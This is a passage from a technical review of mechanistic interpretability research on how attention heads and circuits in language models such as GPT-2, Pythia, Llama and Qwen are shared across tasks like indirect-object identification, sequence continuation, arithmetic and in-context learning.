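These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. In addition, head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong answers should help with almost any question that lists its options, whether or not the rest of the IOI circuit is involved. Inhibition head 12.3 has a similar direct effect, but it is too small to explain the improvement.

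The mover heads' response is more informative. Merullo and colleagues measured it on the 496 prompts the model had already answered correctly, so that changes in accuracy couldn't distort the comparison. The heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 per cent, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or increased. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the heads the researchers had not altered, those with the largest direct effect on the answer beforehand tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69).

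This response matches the prediction from IOI. The mover heads could have attended anywhere, but they attended less to the colours that the inhibition heads marked, just as they attend less to a repeated name. The experiment shows that the connection between these two groups of heads has the same effect on colours as on names. An overlap count can't show this, because it doesn't measure what the shared heads do. The count is even misleading here, because it treats the inhibition heads as a difference between the circuits, although their connection to the mover heads works in both tasks.

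GPT-2 medium doesn't use this link well when it answers the colour question unaided. Merullo and colleagues suspect a problem of timing. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. The model can therefore apply the same mechanism to both tasks, but does so successfully only on IOI.

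### The inhibition signal in lists and altered prompts

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a follow-up study of GPT-2 small, found a task on which the inhibition heads are active without intervention. The study broke each head's weights down into simple parts, each of which can write along only one direction of the residual stream. In each inhibition head, one or two of these parts carried most of the signal to the mover head being studied. Changing the strength of one such part in a single head could make the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were, which confirms that the signal is mostly about position.

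They then gave the model a list of objects, followed by the same list in a different order with one object missing, and tested whether it would name the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as the IOI account predicts. Steering three of the heads according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. On lists of eight, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, similar to the unaltered model's accuracy on lists of four.

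With about nine or ten objects, the settings that pick out each position began to break into fragments, and steering helped less. As in the colour experiment, the researchers used the correct answer to choose the setting. But here the heads were already attending to the right words, so this experiment is better evidence that the model itself uses the inhibition mechanism beyond IOI.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the IOI task but repeated the correct name as well, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the last clause. The circuits for these prompts contained all 26 original heads and added only connections, with edge IoUs of 0.92 and 0.85. They also found that running one task's circuit on another can mislead. The original circuit did better than the full model on the new prompts,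 because ablating everything else had removed the paths that detect the repetition of "Mary". The circuit therefore inhibited only "John" and got the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

In a more recent paper, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied different tasks in a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly available research models. They selected eight heads that made the model's preference for "yes" or "no" depend on how often two letters occurred in a long string. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as statements that an item was open or not closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads matter to both tasks, but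 both tasks require a yes or no answer, so some of the heads may only help produce that kind of answer and play no part in weighing evidence.

### Larger and newer models

The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects seems to shrink in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits in each task, for both GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large, all of them mover heads, and none in GPT-2 XL.

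Merullo and colleagues examined the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL on the colour task. Four acted as mover heads and one as a negative mover head in both tasks, even though the most important heads differ between the tasks. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same result, which makes two tasks less likely to depend on the same heads.

The drop from 78 per cent to zero probably exaggerates the change. The analysis of the larger models covers only the last step of each circuit. It also counts only the top ten heads, which is a stricter cut-off because ten is less than 1 per cent of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. The tasks could share many heads that ranked just below the top ten.

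The same functions appear outside GPT-2. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined IOI in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All the models used mover heads steered by inhibition heads, along with heads that lower the score of the wrong name, much as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. The smallest model did not use duplicate-token heads.

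In that smallest model, individual heads lost their roles during training and other heads took over, while the overall procedure stayed the same. One mover head stopped acting as a mover after about 30 billion tokens of training. These results show that a function can outlast the head that performs it, but they concern a single task, so they aren't evidence that different tasks share components.

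The evidence for newer models is thinner. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads one at a time in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing a single head reduced the IOI logit difference by about 90 per cent or more in each model, whereas in Pythia models it took two to five removals to reduce it by 80 per cent. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the attention design of Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share part of their computation, but notes that the two families also differ in training.

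In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in the first layer, where it can read only the tokens and their positions. It therefore can't be a mover head that responds to inhibition heads, which would have to come before it. Removing a single first-layer head in these models also destroys their recall of facts, which suggests that such heads supply something far more basic than the choice between two names. The critical head's importance therefore doesn't show that it does the work of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Venkatesh didn't trace what the heads do, so we don't know whether Qwen2.5 picks out "Mary" with the same sequence of steps as GPT-2.

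## Counting and arithmetic written in digits, words and months

IOI and the colour question look different but share much of the same procedure. Counting allows a stricter comparison because the operation stays the same while the notation changes. "May" follows "April" just as "5" follows "4" and "five" follows "four". A model could have one mechanism for all three that works on positions in a sequence, or have learned each list separately.

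### Three sequences in GPT-2 small

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for circuits that continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. They placed each sequence in filler text, so the model had to pick out the sequence before it could extend it. One prompt starts with "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3", continues this way up to 5, and ends with a fifth name and "born in", which GPT-2 small should complete with "6". The values ran from 1 to 12 to match the months, and each task had 1,536 prompts.

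The corrupted prompts keep the filler but replace the sequence with random members of the same type, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". The metric is the logit of the next member minus the logit of the last one given, which is "6" minus "5" for a sequence ending in "5". Starting from the whole model, Lan and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its average output on corrupted prompts. If at least 80 per cent of the logit difference remained, they removed the component permanently. They swept back and forth through the layers until a sweep removed nothing.

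The listed circuits contain 14 heads for numerals, 19 for number words and 13 for months. All but one of the numeral heads are also in the number-word circuit, giving an IoU of 0.65. The months circuit has an IoU of 0.42 with numerals and 0.45 with number words. Eight heads are in all three circuits, whereas even two random circuits of these sizes would share only one or two. Each sequence circuit shares only two to four heads with the IOI circuit, about as many as expected by chance.

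The table shows how much of the logit difference GPT-2 small lost when Lan and colleagues removed each of the most important shared components separately from the intact model. Head 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero.

| Component | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens of any kind | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Head 4.4 | Links neighbouring members of a sequence | 13% | 52% | 54% |
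| Head 7.11 | Brings information about recent members to the end of the prompt | 47% | 62% | 47% |
| Head 9.1 | Attends to the last member and promotes the next | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| MLP 9 | Produces the next member | 71% | 84% | 84% |

Lan and colleagues tested head 4.4 on prompts with months in the right order and numerals in random order. The head attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, so it seems to detect order as well as type. Head 1.5 attended between members of the same type in any order, but it is only in the numeral and number-word circuits.

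Lan and colleagues also converted the residual stream after each layer directly into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. In the early layers, the top-scoring token was often unrelated to the sequence. After layer 8 it was usually the last member given, and after layer 9 it was the next member. This happened in 99.7 per cent of numeral prompts, 97 per cent of month prompts and 91 per cent of number-word prompts. Head 9.1 and MLP 9 are both in layer 9, so the timing doesn't show which one finds the next member. Lan and colleagues credit mainly the MLP block, and the much larger losses from removing it support their view.

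The circuits share parts but are not interchangeable. The next table gives the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained on each task when only one circuit was left intact.

| Circuit kept | Numerals task | Number-words task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

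The number-word circuit works on all three tasks. This is expected, since it is the largest circuit and contains nearly all the numeral heads. The months circuit works much less well on numbers. Scores can exceed 100 per cent because ablation also removes components that make the right answer less likely.

### Overlap that comes from the prompts

Lan and colleagues used the same templates for all three tasks, so "Ham bought in February" in one dataset becomes "Ham bought in 2" in another. Some of the overlap may come from processing the filler words around the sequence. Head 0.1 is the clearest case because it responds to repetition in general, and they conclude that it isn't specific to sequences. The corrupted prompts contain the same filler, but the ablation averages over prompts with different names and objects, so it probably erases information about the filler too.

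Head 7.11 is harder to classify. It may pass on the members of the sequence, or it may detect that another member should come next. Comparing the sequence tasks with IOI can't show which, because IOI differs from them in both operation and wording. A better control would keep the filler and remove the counting, for example by repeating the same month in every sentence.

Lan and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, using bare sequences without filler. The circuits for numerals, number words and months each contained roughly 80 to 90 heads. All three shared 16 heads, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing one of these, head 20.17, from the circuits reduced performance by 57 per cent on numerals, 40 per cent on number words and 27 per cent on months. This head resembles head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, and another shared head, 5.25, resembles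 GPT-2 small's head 4.4. The overlap therefore doesn't depend on filler, though the three tasks still share the format of a bare list.

Lan and colleagues then removed each task's full set of heads and tested Llama-2-7B on related prompts. The model got 96 to 100 per cent of sequences with steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100 wrong, and 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions wrong. With 100 random heads removed instead, it got 4 to 28 per cent of the sequences and 20 to 33 per cent of the arithmetic problems wrong. These differences are large, but a set of 80 or more useful heads could contain many that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani's ablations of six tasks also found that addition has components of its own, so a model that loses both addition and counting doesn't necessarily use the same circuit for both.

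Removing only the three most important shared heads is more informative. This made the model fail on 37 per cent of questions such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?", compared with 13 per cent when three random heads were removed. On questions asking for the date a given number of days later, the figures were 24 and 9 per cent. There were about 40 questions of each kind, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. Some errors were small, such as answering September 12th instead of September 14th when asked for the date 26 days after August 19th.

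### Successor heads

*Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* (Gould, Ho and colleagues) had already found that head 9.1 was one of two heads mainly responsible for continuing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Heads of this kind, called successor heads, turn a token from an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) later found them in several model families, including Pythia and Llama-2, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

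The search for such heads needs no prompts with sequences in them. The researcher takes the model's representation of a single token after the first MLP block, passes it through the weights that determine what a head writes, and converts the result into token scores. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which the next member comes out on top. (Lan and colleagues use a looser version, which accepts the next member anywhere in the top five.)

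Gould, Ong and colleagues separate a token's representation into two parts, one for its position in a list and one for the kind of list, to explain how one head can serve many lists. Adding the part for second place to the part for months gives a vector that the model decodes as "February". A head that raises the position by one and leaves the other part unchanged would work on any list. Within the position part, they found "mod-10 features", which represent the last digit of a number, so 3, 13 and 23 share one. They could change which number the head produced by adding and subtracting these features.

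This account is incomplete. The edits with mod-10 features did not work for days of the week or letters, and the features don't explain why successor heads favour larger numbers over smaller ones in general. Recombined vectors were less reliable when the head had to increment them than when the model only had to decode them. Successor heads can also have other functions, as one in a Pythia model contributed to acronyms and to copying earlier words.

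Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary replication in an 18-layer model. The best head mapped about 80 per cent of the tokens to their successors. Given "1", it raised the score of "2" most, but it also raised the scores of "two", "second" and "February", which fits the idea that the model represents position and list separately. When the researchers ablated heads on real sequences, the three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth by effect. Fast gradient-based attribution scores agreed poorly with the ablation results beyond the top head, so a circuit found by attribution alone could leave out some successor heads.

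In GPT-2 small, attention head 9.1 treats months differently from numbers. Lan and colleagues measured successor scores of 87 per cent for numerals and 91 per cent for number words, against about 3 per cent for an average head. For "August", however, the head's top outputs are forms of "eighth" and "ninth", not "September". Yet removing the head hurts the months task more than either number task. A later component, perhaps MLP 9, would have to turn the rank back into a month. If so, the tasks share the counting step, but months need an extra conversion.

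### Whether shared circuits help with arithmetic in words

A shared mechanism is useful because a skill learned in one notation should also work in another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers. Each problem came in digits ("44 + 22 ="), in English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), in Spanish and in Italian. The paper tested 13 models from six families, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Their median accuracy was 87 per cent in digits, 36 per cent in English, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

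The corrupted prompt swaps plus and minus, so 44 + 22 becomes 44 − 22. Because the models often get verbal problems wrong, de Varda and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the metric with the model's own answers, y to the original prompt and y′ to the swapped one. The model's preference between them when it reads a prompt z is

m(z) = log P(y | z) − log P(y′ | z)

They rescaled this preference to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the swapped one, then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to it at the last token of the prompt. The circuit for a notation is the top 1 per cent of neurons by average score. Because the swap changes the sign but not the numbers, this comparison finds neurons whose activity depends on the sign and misses those that respond only to 44 or 22.

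The English circuit had an average IoU of 0.145 with the digit circuit, the Spanish one 0.078 and the Italian one 0.069. If the circuits are the same size, they share about a quarter of their neurons in English and an eighth in Italian. This overlap is small but well above the IoU of 0.005 expected by chance. The languages ranked in the same order in every model, and this order matches their order of accuracy. Models with more overlap were also better at verbal arithmetic, with a correlation of 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 for Italian was not statistically significant across 13 models.

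De Varda and colleagues measured the loading of each verbal problem, which is the sum of the attribution scores of all neurons in the digit circuit while the model reads the problem. Problems with a higher loading were more likely to be solved, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, but success was still far from certain when it was high, so the measure predicts failure better than success.

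Attribution patching is an approximation, so the researchers also copied the digit circuit's activations from the original verbal prompt into the swapped one. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and notation, this restored more of the original preference on problems the model had solved than on those it had not. The relationship was much weaker for random neurons. However, the loading predicted accuracy no better than the model's uncertainty about its next token did. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in correctness in English and uncertainty for 12 per cent. In Spanish, the figures were 5 and 20 per cent.

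At 7 per cent accuracy, the Italian circuit mostly reflects what the model does when it gets the answer wrong. The low overlap for Italian therefore doesn't show how much a model shares between notations when it can do arithmetic in both. De Varda and colleagues addressed part of this problem in Llama-3.1-8B by choosing problems so that accuracy was 80 per cent in every notation. The circuit for each notation then predicted success in each of the others, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53, and the highest were between verbal notations. These results suggest that the notations share some neurons for arithmetic and that the verbal ones have more in common with each other.

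### The same expression with a different operation

If circuits overlapped mainly because their prompts were similar, two tasks that use the same expression should have similar circuits even when only one requires calculation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared such tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3", and in another it does the same calculation in words. In a third it spells out the expression without calculating, and in a fourth it turns the words back into symbols.

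Kisako and colleagues used EAP-IG and kept the top 2.5 per cent of connections. The two calculation circuits had a relatively high IoU, as did the two conversion circuits, but the circuits for calculating and spelling out the same expression were not especially similar. Cross-task faithfulness followed much the same pattern, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where the spelling circuit could also calculate reasonably well. They suspect that the fixed cut-off included connections that spelling doesn't need.

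This is better evidence that the operation itself contributes to the overlap than Lan and colleagues' results are. The wording still isn't fully controlled, because both calculation prompts begin with "The answer to" and the conversion prompts don't. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because only the first token of the answer counts. When the task is to spell out "2 * 1 + 3", that token is just "two".

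*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares symbols, computer code and word problems, which have less wording in common. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division alike, the overlap between the three notations' sets of top-ranked neurons rose and then fell as the sets grew, whereas overlap by chance would only have risen. The neurons that matter most to arithmetic therefore seem to form a small core that all three notations use, while lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one notation.

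## Attention heads that serve many tasks

The comparisons so far began with two or more tasks and counted the units their circuits share. Researchers can also begin with a single head and find which tasks depend on it, as they did with successor heads. Several other kinds of head appear in so many settings that they probably account for part of the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

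The induction heads that help detect a repeated name in IOI can also continue a pattern, by raising the score of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by this narrow copying behaviour and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning in general, which is a model's ability to adapt to its prompt without any change to its weights.

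The usual test for induction heads is to give a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of the language doesn't help predict them.

The early evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning came from models with one to three layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, as Yin and Steinhardt recount in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Induction heads appeared during training just as the models got better at in-context learning, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ablating the heads reduced this ability.

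Retrieval heads also copy from earlier in the prompt, but researchers find them with long documents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, took an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and inserted a sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They then asked the model what the best thing to do there was. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model produces that token, the head's highest attention is on the same token in the inserted sentence. Each head's score is

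retrieval score = (tokens of the inserted sentence that the head copies) / (tokens in the inserted sentence)

averaged over about 600 trials per model. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. In models from four families, 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed it, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same test.

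The score shows only that a head's attention coincides with the output, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads to see whether the model depends on them. When they masked the top 50, about 5 per cent of all heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50 per cent. Masking random heads did much less harm. The masked models still wrote fluently but gave made-up answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads were active in every trial. Weaker heads copied only certain parts of the sentence, so a model without its strongest heads might mention the sandwich but leave out the park.

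In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also impaired answers to questions about recent news articles, lowering the score by 9.2 per cent in one comparison and 23.1 per cent in another. On general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, masking them clearly hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but had little effect when it answered at once. A circuit for "mathematics problems" would therefore include these heads when the model is told to reason first, but might omit them when it is told to answer at once.

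### A head that suppresses copying

Copying can also cause wrong predictions. Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the head's main role across all of the model's training text. The same head is one of the two negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

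Both halves of the mechanism were tested on the head's weights, which don't depend on any prompt. When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's score in particular. For 84.7 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose scores fell most. When the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to earlier occurrences of it. In an idealised calculation that paired each prediction with every token in the vocabulary, the matching token attracted the most attention 95.7 per cent of the time.

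To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression and ran the model on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect ablated)

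The result was 76.9 per cent. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but that effect provides most of the head's benefit to prediction. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the suppression is strong or weak, and the remaining 23 per cent could come from other functions of the head or from imprecision in their description.

Copy suppression also complicates ablation. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main mover heads in IOI, later heads made up for part of the loss. The two negative mover heads accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation, because they had less to suppress once the mover heads stopped copying the name. The damage from ablating a mover head therefore understates its contribution in the intact model.

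### Heads that carry a task

Suppose a prompt gives several pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", then a new word. The model has to infer from the examples that it should produce the new word's opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found attention heads that carry this information about the task to the end of the prompt.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first averages each head's output over many prompts for one task. It then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" instead of "cold" and the examples no longer show a rule. A head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer when its average output from the proper prompts replaces its output on the shuffled ones. The paper averages these scores over many tasks and, in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, keeps the top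 10 of 448 heads. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task with no examples at all. Todd and colleagues tested six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French, on queries the model could answer when given ten proper examples. Without examples, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x" means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 55 per cent of the time with the vector and 1.5 per cent without it.

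The vector had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers computation in later components rather than containing the answer. The circuits for finding opposites and for translating could therefore share all their function-vector heads and differ in all later components. The method is also biased towards finding overlap, because averaging over tasks selects heads that matter to many tasks and misses those that matter to only one.

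### Which heads drive learning from examples

Todd and colleagues showed how adding the heads' output affects a model. Yin and Steinhardt removed these heads to test whether models need them, and compared them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models studied, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The two scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head scores higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads therefore tends to remove some heads that also encode the task.

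To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared any in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, then removed function-vector heads but spared any in the top 2 per cent for induction. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing these induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing these function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

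The comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage, because their score already measures an effect on tasks with examples, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by selecting the heads on one set of tasks and testing the ablations on another.

Their results conflict less with the original finding about induction heads than they seem to. The older measure is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank with model size. Induction heads seem to help a model use the earlier part of an ordinary text, while function-vector heads seem to help it infer a task from examples. Researchers had called both abilities in-context learning.

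The label that fits a head can change during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that these heads switch from induction to a more effective mechanism. The heads may instead keep both functions and score lower on induction because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms performance. But their preferred explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

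### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Copying involves at least two kinds of head. Llama-2's tokenizer splits the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head copies one of these tokens at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy the whole word.

The researchers placed a word of several tokens after a random sequence, then repeated the sequence up to the point where the word should follow. To score a head, they copied its output at that point into a run whose first half contained different tokens, and measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token one step later. A head that carries only the next token shouldn't affect the one after it, so an effect there suggests that the head copied the word as a unit. To score ordinary token copying, they used random tokens in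 place of the word and measured the probability of the first one.

In all four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, few heads scored highly on both the token-copying and concept-copying tests. Token-copying heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept-copying heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, where earlier work suggests that models gather its meaning. Single heads have little effect; even the strongest concept-copying head in Llama-2-7B, head 14.1, raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points.

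Ablating many heads at once had clearer effects. Removing the top concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7B reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and opposites, but didn't affect verbatim copying. Without its token-copying heads, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still do tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy English words after either ablation, since it can copy them both ways. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it instead. Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a Python loop as shorter, equivalent code. The separation was less clear in Pythia and for single-token words.

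Translation also shows that concept-copying heads supply the word, while function-vector heads supply the instruction for what to do with it. When Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama-2-7B's concept-copying heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead transferred the outputs of function-vector heads between two translation prompts, the output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same. The division isn't complete, because in each of the two Llama models the same head has both the highest concept-copying score and the highest function-vector score.

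### One function or several

These results could mean that each head has one function that many tasks use, so a single good description of the head would apply to all of them. Copy suppression in GPT-2 small is the best evidence for this view, because McDougall and colleagues tested their description on ordinary text instead of a particular task. The results could also mean that what a head does depends on the task, so a description from one task may be wrong for the next.

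Analyses of the features in heads' outputs support the second reading. For example, head 10.2 in GPT-2 small both copies digits and continues web links, and Kissane and colleagues roughly estimated that most of the model's heads have more than one role. However, a single broader description can sometimes cover roles that look separate. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B is among the strongest token-copying heads but also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept.

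A direct test has to change the task while keeping the information in the prompt constant. If the rest of the text also changes, a head may behave differently only because the words are different. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reports such a test using small graphs. Each prompt stated whether each of the arrows A to B, B to C, and A to C was present. One instruction asked whether the path from A to C through B was complete, and the other asked whether the direct arrow from A to C was present. The two questions could have different correct answers for the same graph.

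### The same heads under different instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett followed three heads at increasing depths, and a later point in the residual stream, in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how a head affects later parts by pushing its output two standard deviations in each direction along the axis that best distinguishes the two instructions:

influence of head i on site j = (position of j after the positive push − position of j after the negative push) / 4

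The position of j is also measured in standard deviations. In the smallest model, a version of Falcon-H1, when the instruction changed from the path to the direct arrow, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on the second went from −0.015 to almost zero. These changes are proportionally large, but the effects are tiny, at one or two hundredths of a standard deviation per standard deviation of push.

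Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance. They measured importance by replacing each site's output with its average and recording the effect on the answer. This result provides little evidence about heads, because the point in the residual stream made up at least 97.8 per cent of the squared size of the importance pattern. When they left that point out, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

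A second experiment tested what the heads respond to. The prompt told the model which of two facts to judge as true or false, and Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations under the two instructions and added it to the residual stream before layer 12. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this made the model judge the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits of the same size never changed the answer.

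The next table shows how strongly two heads in each model responded to each fact when the written instruction specified fact 1. Each figure is the mean squared change in the head's output when the fact changes from absent to present.

| Head | Fact 1, before the edit | Fact 1, after | Fact 2, before the edit | Fact 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 26.9 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 32.7 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
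| Qwen 24.17 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 32.13 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

The responses to the two facts almost exactly swap. This rules out a fixed description such as "this head reports fact 1", but we would also expect it from a head whose single function is to pass on whichever fact the question concerns. Mover heads in IOI similarly copy "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another without changing function.

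The change also extends far beyond these heads. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head in both models on a scale where 1 means a complete switch to the other fact. The median score in the last nine layers was 0.93 for Gemma and 0.85 for Qwen. Restoring one of the heads in the table to its output before the edit reversed less than 2 per cent of the change in the answer. Most late heads may therefore be passing on a selection made by earlier components.

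A head's effect on later parts of the model needs a separate test, because a head that responds to a different fact also produces a different output. Mohapatra and Bassett therefore added an identical change to the second head's output in each model and measured the third head's response. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph problems and asked the models whether two arrows were both present. The change imitated the appearance of one arrow, which could affect the answer only if the other arrow was already there. The third head's mean squared response was larger when the change could affect the answer, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen.

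This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the same output can have different effects. The difference arises in the components that receive the second head's signal, so it doesn't show that the head's own function has changed. The test changed only a fact and kept the instruction the same, so the effect depends on context more broadly, not specifically on the task. In the models without fine-tuning, allowing for the current task cut the error in predicting the third head's response by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

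All the tasks in these experiments require a true-or-false answer about the same kind of fact. In most of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett chose heads that contributed to such answers. The results therefore support a middle position for related tasks, in which a head can keep the same general function while the instruction determines what it acts on and how much its output matters. The results don't address heads like 10.2 in GPT-2 small, whose functions seem unrelated to each other.

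### Labels drawn from a single task

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small mainly suppresses copying, but it is easy to mislabel if it is studied only on tasks whose answer is always a copy. In IOI, the right answer is always a name that already occurs in the prompt, so the head always appears to work against the model. Researchers who studied repeated sequences found the same behaviour and called such heads "anti-induction heads", a name that describes them as favouring wrong answers. On ordinary text, the head often helps. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", GPT-2 small tends to repeat "Adobe", and suppressing that word makes the correct continuation, "passwords", more likely.

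The search method affects which components two circuits appear to share. McDougall and colleagues note that a method that selects only components that help with the answer may miss negative heads. Such a method could leave head 10.7 out of the IOI circuit but include it in the circuit for a task where copying gives the wrong answer. The comparison would then count the head as a difference between the tasks, even though it suppresses copying in both.

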